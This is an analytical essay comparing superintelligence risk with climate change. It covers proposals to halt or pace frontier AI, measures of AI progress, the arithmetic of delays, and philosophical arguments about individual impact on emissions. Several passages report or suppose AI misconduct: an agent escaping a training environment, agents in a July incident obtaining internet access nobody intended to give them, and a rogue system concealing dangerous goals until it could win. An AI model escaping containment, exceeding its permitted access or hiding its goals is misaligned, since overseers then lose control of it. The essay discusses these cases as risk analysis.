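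Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise would be more credible if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind, since commercial pressure will always push it to continue for another year.

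Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, that the industry should not supervise itself. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, whereas evaluators whom a company invites in can lose their access and may hope for a well-paid job there. Amodei partly answers this in the November essay by calling for a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block dangerous models, but the objection stands until such a law exists.

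In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how far AI may surpass people, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, alignment alone would not be a complete remedy.

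OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure of progress. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to measure and leaves little room for dispute, provided that every company uses the same text. But it is a poor guide to danger on its own. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had much more training in using tools and carrying out plans, and the score contains no information about a model's goals.

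Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI presents the post as a starting point and says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It can also cite its decision in September 2026 to pause the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. A vague threshold would change little, while a strict one could be almost as demanding as a halt, because a company that could never demonstrate adequate safeguards could never go further.

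### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that everything depends on one critical attempt. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming something like a separate species. Their later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that "normal" does not mean unimportant or easy to adapt to.

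In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at planning, but what it can do also depends on the tools, money and authority that people give it. They expect companies and governments to extend that access slowly, over decades, because of regulation and the need to show that a system is reliable. Society would then have many chances to notice and correct mistakes, which Yudkowsky says it will not have.

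Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses measures such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access, most of which engineers already use elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping AI in a few hands because this concentrates power and one failure could then affect everybody. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the position on catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track."

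Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about speed is the easiest part of their argument to challenge. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China may lead governments to remove the obstacles this prediction depends on. AI companies are an especially important exception to slow adoption. Hospitals and banks may take years to trust a new model, but the leading developers already use theirs to write most of their code. The July incident also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because the agents obtained internet access that nobody had meant to give them. Finally, resilience is little help against an event that kills everyone.

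Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the agents exploited ordinary security weaknesses, which ordinary security work can fix. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges this, though it disagrees with them. A ban could entrench a few powerful companies and hold back useful tools. This is a good reason to start with measures that help in either case, such as better computer security, audits and incident reporting. But those measures may not be enough if Yudkowsky is right, and the experiments so far do not settle which view of a much more capable system is correct.

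### Whether "do not build it" is a remedy

No known method of building superintelligence meets both conditions at the start of this section. Beeson's second premise, that people have no remedy, is correct if "remedy" means such a method. But a lasting halt to building superintelligence would be a remedy, because nobody could lose control of a system that didn't exist. Beeson counts a rapid end to fossil fuels as a remedy even though many leaders ignore it, so he cannot consistently exclude a halt just because governments are unlikely to agree to one.

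The two remedies would require different sacrifices. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and ending their use overnight would be a disaster. Ending their use is still a realistic remedy because solar panels, batteries and other technologies can provide much of what people use the fuels for. Large cuts in emissions would cost only a small share of world output. Nobody depends on superintelligence, and under the plan by Scher and colleagues people would keep the AI they have. They would give up what a safe superintelligence might have done for them, which may have no substitute.

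Those benefits could be very large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Suppose that a safe superintelligence could be ready at once and would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then cost 30 million lives, or 0.375 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a halt saves more lives than it costs as long as it reduces the risk by more than 0.375 percentage points for each year it lasts. The table shows the longest halt that would be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk:

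| Estimate of the risk | Longest worthwhile halt |
|---|---|
| Median sceptic in the 2023 debate: 0.12% | 4 months |
| AI researchers in 2023, lower median: 5% | 13 years |
| Median worried participant after the debate: 20% | 53 years |
| MIRI's research leaders: 90% | 240 years |

The calculation treats every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone alive, although some of these estimates also cover outcomes that people would survive. It also assumes that superintelligence would arrive immediately and save so many lives, which weakens the case for a halt. Less capable AI might find many of the same cures during a halt, in which case fewer people would die because of the delay, and counting future generations would justify a much longer wait. But a halt that ended before anyone had solved alignment might only postpone the danger.

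The number of people who would have to cooperate also differs. Ending fossil-fuel use involves nearly every government and the owners of hundreds of millions of cars, boilers and factories. For now, a halt to frontier AI would directly affect a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. But it would have to bind every group that could build a superintelligence, and MIRI says that action by America and a few close allies would not be enough. More groups could become able to build one as computing gets cheaper, so the ban would need continual enforcement, whereas a solar farm keeps saving fuel after the politicians who funded it leave office.

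Stopping AI development may also become more expensive over time. MIRI warns that shutting down the most advanced systems will do more damage as the economy comes to rely on AI. Each year of investment also adds to the number of people who would lose money from a halt. Clean energy, by contrast, has become cheaper as people have bought more of it.

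## Speed, partial success and irreversible steps

Climate change is largely a cumulative problem, while superintelligence looks more like a threshold problem, in which a single event causes most of the harm. If governments permanently cut CO2 emissions by 95 per cent, they would prevent about 95 per cent of the warming that further emissions would otherwise cause. But if a ban stopped 95 per cent of the groups able to build a superintelligence, the rest could still build one.

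The difference matters less when nobody knows where the line is. Let *x* be how far a danger has advanced, in degrees of warming or in AI capability, and suppose that crossing a threshold *T* does harm *D*. The expected harm is

*D* × P(*T* ≤ *x*)

where P is the probability that the threshold lies at or below *x*. Lowering *x* a little lowers this probability a little, so partial success has value even against a threshold. But the reduction has to last. If people reach the same *x* a year later, the probability is unchanged, and the delay helps only if they spent the year making the crossing safer.

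### Why every tonne of CO2 counts

Warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted:

warming = *k* × total emissions

In 2021 the IPCC put *k* at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. The line is almost straight because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs most of the infrared at the wavelengths it absorbs best. But as emissions accumulate, oceans and plants take up a smaller share of them, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

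People emit about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which adds 0.018°C of warming. Five years of emissions at that rate add 0.09°C, or 0.05 to 0.13°C across the IPCC's range. UNEP gives a rounded figure of 0.1°C. A country that emits 1 per cent of the world's CO2 and stops five years early prevents only about 0.0009°C of warming, but it does so whatever other countries do.

Delay has already made the best available result worse. According to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reprinted, cutting emissions by 5 per cent a year from 2019 could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. The most ambitious path starting in 2025 requires cuts of 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, and warming still peaks at 1.7–1.8°C.

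### Tipping points

Some parts of the climate system do have thresholds. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which a change keeps itself going even if temperatures stop rising. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022 and gave these estimates, with ranges in brackets:

| System | Warming at the tipping point | Time for the change to unfold | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
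| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | About 10 years | Loss of fisheries and coastal protection |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | About 3 metres of sea-level rise |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | About 7 metres of sea-level rise |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | Colder Europe, shifted tropical rains |

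As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so when its edge retreats, thicker ice meets the sea and flows out faster, which causes further retreat. The Atlantic circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. Meltwater dilutes the salt, so less water sinks and the current brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Corals expel the algae that feed them when the sea stays too hot, and they die if heatwaves return before they recover.

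The world has warmed by 1.4°C, which is within the threshold ranges for both ice sheets and for coral reefs. The 2025 Global Tipping Points Report put the reefs' threshold at about 1.2°C, which would mean warming has already passed it.

These thresholds strengthen the case for partial cuts, because nobody knows exactly where they are. If the West Antarctic threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3°C, the 2.8°C of warming that UNEP projects under current policies would have a 90 per cent chance of crossing it. A peak of 1.8°C would have a 40 per cent chance. Each tenth of a degree avoided within that range would lower the chance by five percentage points.

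The time spent above a threshold also matters. An ice sheet responds so slowly that it might survive a few decades of excess warmth, but a reef probably would not. UNEP therefore wants governments to shorten the overshoot as well as lower the peak. Once an ice sheet has largely melted, returning to the earlier temperature would not be enough to restore it, because its surface would be lower, where the air is too warm.

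Irreversible changes can be slow. Three metres of sea-level rise would average 15 centimetres a century if spread over 2,000 years, and 60 centimetres a century if spread over 500. People would lose coastal cities but have time to move. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could disrupt harvests across a continent within a few decades, which is much harder to adapt to. If one of these thresholds were crossed, there would still be reason to avoid the others.

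### The argument that there is only one chance

Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets one "critical try" at superintelligence depends on three premises:

1. AI capability will rise so fast that developers go from systems that could not take control to one that could before they understand what they have built.
2. The failures of weaker systems will not reveal how the stronger one would fail.
3. Nobody could reverse the stronger system's failure.

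If all three are true, alignment can be exceptionally dangerous even if it is not unusually hard. Suppose that any new method has a 30 per cent chance of working. Engineers who can survive failures and try five independent methods have an 83 per cent chance that at least one works, while engineers with a single attempt have a 30 per cent chance.

The main reason to expect a fast rise is recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2–10 years and emerge with abilities that make present judgements about its limits irrelevant. Such a loop could shorten the time available. For example, if the next generation of models takes six months to build and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, six generations take 22 months instead of 36. The total never exceeds 30 months, however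 many generations follow. But limited chip supplies, slow experiments or a shortage of new ideas could stop the intervals from shrinking.

One reply is that developers will build many intermediate systems, each only slightly more capable than the last, so a method that worked on one would probably work on the next. This is reasonable for most properties of a model, but the chance to take control may appear abruptly even if ability grows smoothly, because a small improvement can be enough to turn an attempt that would have failed into one that succeeds.

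Warning incidents are a stronger reason for hope. Real systems make misjudgements, so one with dangerous goals might reveal them before it was able to win. If developers built 20 such systems and each had a 10 per cent chance of acting too early, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one visible failure. The chance would be lower if the systems were copies of one another and shared the same judgement. The Hugging Face attack in July was a milder visible failure, and it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. Present models therefore produce informative failures, although fixing those may not reveal what a more capable model would do.

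In his November essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A rogue system might then face thousands of equally capable opposing systems, which challenges the premise that nobody could reverse a failure. But this defence works only if the opposing systems are trustworthy and ready in time. If every company used similar training methods, they might share the rogue system's faults.

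The argument's strongest claim is that failure would be permanent, at least if it kills everyone, and its weakest is that there will be no failures to learn from. Much therefore depends on how fast capability rises. If it rises over decades, people have many opportunities to respond to warnings and are less likely to face a single final attempt.

Some dangers from AI, including fraud, cyberattacks and job losses, grow gradually rather than appearing once a threshold is crossed, and each protection reduces them. Humanity might even lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another until it could no longer take them back.

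### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is the logarithm of the perplexity score described earlier. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

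Lower loss does not always mean greater ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. He still thinks the data suggest that progress is accelerating, because pretraining is now improving again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

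The break also has a less dramatic explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the gains from two years of delayed research came all at once. If so, the flat period was as unusual as the steep one, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times it.

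METR itself noted in December that two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break, which also suggests a smaller change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and that neither company has kept accelerating since. A single doubling halves the time people have to learn, but repeated doublings could leave them almost none.

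AI's performance at work lags behind the most striking projections. An AI system's task horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed at Google. Because real work is messier than a test, this is good evidence against the projections, but it does not show that the lag will last.

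The best evidence on recursive self-improvement is largely secret. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. People outside the companies thus have strong reasons to believe that AI is advancing faster than in 2023, but much weaker reasons to believe that the acceleration is now self-reinforcing.

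### How much time a delay buys

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland and colleagues simulated this postponement with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that it delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They think the true delay would be slightly longer. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

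A waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes has more effect if it applies to each new model. The table combines estimates by Lifland with those in Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
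| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The reasoning behind them is easier to check. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days if all research stopped during the waits. But researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so most of the waiting would slow them only a little. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström compared the September plan to a driver in fog slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

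The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. Suppose each extra year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and the risk starts at 10 per cent. A delay of two or three days lowers the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, and a delay of 126 days lowers it by about 0.35 points. After two years the risk is 8.1 per cent, and after ten years it is 3.5 per cent. If each year without a safe superintelligence also leads to the deaths of 0.375 per cent of the people now alive, as in the earlier calculation, waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years.

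Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a delay on that scale, which would hold back superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare. One objection is that chips and research ideas would accumulate during the delay, so progress afterward could be more abrupt than if there had been no delay. This objection is stronger against a pause that limits only the largest training runs than against one that also limits the supply of chips and ends in stages.

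### Whether slowness makes a problem easier

Climate change is slow, which gave people time to learn about it. Scientists had more than a century to test the physics before warming became severe, and engineers had decades to make solar panels cheap. Governments can also try a policy, measure its effect on emissions and change it before much more damage is done.

But a slow problem gives people less reason to act. Cutting global CO2 emissions by a tenth would leave the planet only 0.009°C cooler after five years than it would otherwise have been. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can change the global temperature by more than ten times that in a year. A politician who imposed the cut would face its costs at the next election, when no voter could feel the benefit.

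Economists usually discount future harm, partly because they expect future people to be richer. This widens the gap between costs now and benefits later. Preventing $1,000 of damage in 75 years is worth $109 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and $474 at 1 per cent. A modest disagreement about the rate can therefore determine whether an expensive policy seems worthwhile.

With AI, many of the people who would bear the burden of caution would also benefit from it. This may help explain why 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Few oil workers have made a similar request about drilling. The signatories said the world might need the option to "buy time" but did not yet have the tools.

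Urgency is of limited use if institutions cannot keep up with AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code. A law written for one year's models may not fit the next year's. People are also less likely to feel urgency about a system that does not yet exist and has harmed nobody, so superintelligence could arrive before institutions have learned how to handle it or the public has become alarmed.

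Slowing AI down would allow more time to learn, but each uneventful year could make the restrictions look less necessary. Companies can guard against this by making a delay depend on a result instead of a date, as OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes that proposal but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, has so far used dates to set its own delays.

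## Whether one person's action makes a difference

Beeson thinks ordinary people can do next to nothing about a global problem, and he is right that one person's share is tiny. An average American emits about 16 tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly one part in 2.5 billion of world emissions. But a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious for someone. Philosophers have mostly discussed this using the examples of driving, eating meat and voting, and their arguments apply only partly to AI.

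### The Sunday drive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines taking a gas-guzzling car for a drive on a sunny Sunday afternoon, just for fun. He accepts that climate change is serious and that governments have a duty to limit it. His defence of the driver is the best-known version of the inefficacy objection. In outline:

1. Climate change makes the drive wrong only if the drive harms somebody or breaks some other moral principle.
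2. The drive harms nobody, because the same floods, storms and heatwaves will happen even if the driver stays at home.
3. No other defensible principle forbids the drive.
4. Climate change therefore does not make the drive wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that people can do harm without changing the outcome. If five people are pushing a car with someone inside off a cliff, and three would be enough, a sixth person who joins in shares the blame. He says this is because the sixth person intends the harm and does something unusual, while someone who goes for a Sunday drive does neither. He compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood. This explanation is doubtful, since a person who joined in just for the exercise would also be to blame, and a common act can do as much harm as a rare one.

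He defends the third premise by looking for counterexamples to other principles. One principle forbids people to join a group whose acts together cause harm. But if everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some travellers miss their flights, one more person who talks at the same volume does nothing wrong. Another forbids any act that would be disastrous if everyone did it, but this would condemn people who choose not to have children.

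### The expected-harm reply

Most critics attack the second premise. The driver cannot know that the drive will do no harm, and a small chance of a large harm can be reason enough not to drive. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th leads the butcher to order another crate. A shopper who does not know how many chickens other people have bought has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer.

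The numbers can be much larger without changing the result. Let *h* be the average harm per purchase, and suppose that one purchase in a thousand triggers a harm of 1,000*h*. The expected harm of a single purchase is then

(1/1,000) × 1,000*h* = *h*

This is the same as if every purchase did harm *h* directly.

The butcher's order depends on the day's total, not on a shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and no single customer could have changed that. If 75 do, any one of them could have prevented the third crate by staying away. Since shoppers do not know the total, each purchase still has a 1 in 25 chance of adding a crate to the order. Kagan's one exception is a shopper who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, and who could therefore buy the 67th without causing any more suffering.

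The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that the Sunday drive will almost certainly change who gets hurt. Bakshi (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a puff of exhaust can completely alter the weather within a few decades. Typhoons will then form in different places and kill different people. Nobody can tell whether one drive will do good or harm overall, but extra carbon makes things worse on average, so the expected harm is above zero.

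Bakshi objects that Broome's reasoning would also forbid people to take a breath they could skip, since breathing releases CO2. This doesn't look decisive, because the carbon in a person's breath came from plants that had recently taken it out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing overall. Another objection is that staying at home changes the weather too, so Broome's argument seems to condemn both driving and not driving. This doesn't look decisive either. Staying at home may cause a typhoon somewhere, but it is just as likely to prevent one, while driving adds fossil carbon, which shifts the average effect towards harm.

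### Whether supply chains absorb one person's choice

Kagan's reply works only if the shopper knows little about the butcher. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, while his neighbour burns the rest. If monthly sales ever passed 18,000, the man would print 25,000 the next month instead of 20,000. One purchase would therefore need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000 to cause one extra T-shirt on average. The real chance is far smaller, so a customer who knows these facts can expect to have practically no effect.

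Budolfson believes that real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops can sell old meat to dog-food makers, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, even if the price changes slightly. The effect of a shopper giving up beef may therefore be much smaller than the average effect of one purchase.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them. Crossing one is then less likely but usually has a larger effect. Ranchers who earn less this year will have less to invest next year, and a few may leave the business. Hedden concedes that no general proof can settle the matter, because the answer depends on what the shopper knows. But someone who knows only that buffers exist does not know where the thresholds are.

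In the T-shirt example, the expected effect of one purchase depends heavily on this knowledge. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000. If the standard deviation, which measures how much sales vary, is 500, one more purchase leads Richard to print 0.00000006 extra shirts on average. If it is 1,000, the figure is about 0.02, more than 300,000 times as large. A buyer who is even slightly unsure about future demand therefore cannot treat the effect as zero. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) similarly argues that people considering giving up meat on moral grounds should not be confident that few others will do the same.

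Even 0.02 is well below 1, so Budolfson is right that the expected effect can fall short of the average. But an effect that small might still be enough to make a purchase wrong. Hedden points out that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, a purchase expected to cause only 0.01 extra chickens is hard to justify.

Another post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that if a buffer is so large that one person's restraint is pointless, the restraint of a small group is pointless too. Only a movement large enough to cross the threshold has a reason to act. This removes the apparent conflict between the individual and the group, but people still have to guess how large their movement will become.

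Buffers matter less for driving than for meat, because a parked car burns no petrol. They matter more for flying, because the plane will usually leave without one passenger, and the airline will cut flights only after many people stop booking. Markets can also undo part of a saving, because if many drivers buy less petrol, the price falls and other people buy more. These effects are reasons to count each tonne of emissions a person saves as less than a full tonne, but more than zero.

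### Differences too small to notice

Some harms seem to have no threshold. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man about one drop, too little for him to feel, but all the pints together would end his thirst.

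Kagan thinks such cases are impossible. If no single drop ever changed how a man felt, he would feel as thirsty after ten thousand drops as after none. At least one drop must therefore make a difference, and each donor has some chance of providing it.

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, believes that an act can help even if it has no chance of making a difference. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she observes that many people vote to bring their candidate closer to winning, not because they expect to decide the election. On her view, the duty to limit climate change is imperfect: people must do enough over time but may choose when. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one Sunday drive is not wrong, but thinks someone who drives for fun every Sunday may be failing in this duty.

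Nefsky's view fits the way most people think about charity, but it is hard to see how an act helps if things would have gone exactly as well without it. She is more persuasive when she criticises attempts to avoid the question. On one such view, people should give their water because this makes them part of a group that relieves the thirst. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that if a pint is useless to the project, adding it hardly counts as taking part. If showing concern is enough to count, then holding up a supportive banner would count too. This view fits climate change even less well because, as Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, drivers are not working together on anything.

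The expected-harm reply does not have these difficulties, and for climate change people can put numbers on it.

### What one person's emissions do

In an early estimate, the philosopher John Nolt multiplied an average American's share of emissions, about one two-billionth, by the billions of people he expected climate change to harm over the next thousand years. He concluded that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people, according to the Grantham Centre's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change*. *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change* applies his estimate to a 25-mile drive in a gas-guzzling car, which emits about 14 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. On Nolt's figures, the drive does about six hours of serious harm to one person, which is like taking a friend for a drive and leaving them stranded all afternoon.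 That harm is also equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining somebody's life.

One objection is that causing a two-billionth of the suffering of each of two billion people is less serious than causing all the suffering of one person. This may be true of discomfort, but it is less convincing for deaths, because a person cannot partly die, so extra carbon either changes who dies or does not.

Nolt's method gives the average harm per tonne, when what matters is how much one more tonne adds. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated this directly by multiplying three quantities together for each year from 2020 to 2100 and adding up the yearly results:

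extra deaths per tonne = Σ (extra warming from one tonne × rise in the death rate per degree × deaths expected without climate change)

The rise in the death rate comes from three large studies of temperature and health. Bressler projects about 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2°C of warming and more than 4 million at 4°C. Deaths rise faster as warming increases, so one more tonne does more harm in a hotter world. Each tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, if warming reaches 4.1°C by 2100, and 0.000107 deaths if warming is limited to 2.4°C.

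The table converts these figures into the chance of causing one death. Bressler gives no figure for a single passenger's flight, so the table uses an assumed value of one tonne for a long return trip.

| Source of emissions | CO2 | If warming reaches 4.1°C | If warming is limited to 2.4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-mile drive in a gas-guzzling car | 14 kg | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 660,000 |
| Long return flight | 1 tonne (assumed) | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 9,300 |
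| Average American's year | 16 tonnes | 1 in 280 | 1 in 580 |
| Average American's lifetime | 1,276 tonnes | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 7.3 |

UNEP's projection of 2.8°C under current policies is closer to the cooler scenario, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. The estimates are also very uncertain. In the hotter scenario, Bressler's range runs from 0.000171 fewer deaths per tonne to 0.000678 more, presumably because milder winters could prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. The calculation covers only deaths from heat and cold up to 2100, and including floods, hunger, infectious disease and war would probably raise the total.

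Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do*, measures harm in years of life lost instead of deaths. He tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong. Like Bressler, he finds that the harm done by one person depends heavily on what everybody else does, but each tonne still does some harm even when others act.

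Most people would condemn a hobby that had a 1 in 580 chance each year of killing a stranger, so a risk of that size is not negligible. But the benefits of a trip can outweigh its expected harm. Bressler values the total damage from a tonne at $158 in the cooler scenario and $258 in the hotter one. Someone who would pay that much extra for a flight to see a dying parent can reasonably take it, while someone who would cancel a weekend trip over a $158 surcharge probably should not go.

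### Voting, giving and campaigning

Sinnott-Armstrong believes people have a duty to press their governments to act on climate change, and that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to outlaw such drives than to stay at home and do nothing political. But his own argument also casts doubt on this duty, because one campaigner will hardly ever decide whether a law passes, just as one driver hardly ever decides whether a flood happens. He could reply that a small chance of changing a law is worth taking because so much depends on it, but this is the expected-harm reply, which also counts against the drive.

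The same arithmetic suggests that political action can do more than cutting one's own emissions. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the greener candidate would cut emissions by 500 million tonnes. The vote then saves 50 tonnes on average, as much as an average American emits in three years. If the voter is only 60 per cent sure which candidate would cut emissions, and choosing the wrong one would do equal harm, the figure falls to 10 tonnes. It falls almost to zero where one party is certain to win, because one more vote would not change the result, just as a T-shirt buyer has no effect on Richard.

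Donating money can also achieve more than cutting one's own emissions. The IPCC found many measures that would reduce emissions for less than $20 a tonne. If a charity could prevent emissions at that price, a $320 donation would offset an average American's emissions for a year. *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change* concludes that people who care only about consequences should worry less about their Sunday drives than about how much they give to the world's poor. Few people have to choose between the two, though, because skipping the drive saves money they can give away.

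Some people can do much more through their work. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, credits many of the well-designed parts of America's 2022 climate law to organisations that had spent years developing policies and gaining politicians' trust. A few hundred people with the right skills may have influenced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. But their success was fragile, and the United States restricted its clean-energy tax credits in 2025.

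Personal choices can also spread. Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham found in 2012 that each new set of rooftop solar panels in a Californian neighbourhood made further installations there more likely. If each person who changes persuades *r* others on average, and each of them persuades *r* more, the total number who change is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.2 the total is 1.25 people, and with *r* = 0.5 it is 2. Setting an example therefore increases a person's effect, but multiplies it many times over only if *r* is close to 1. Neighbours are more likely to notice solar panels than a flight that somebody did not take.

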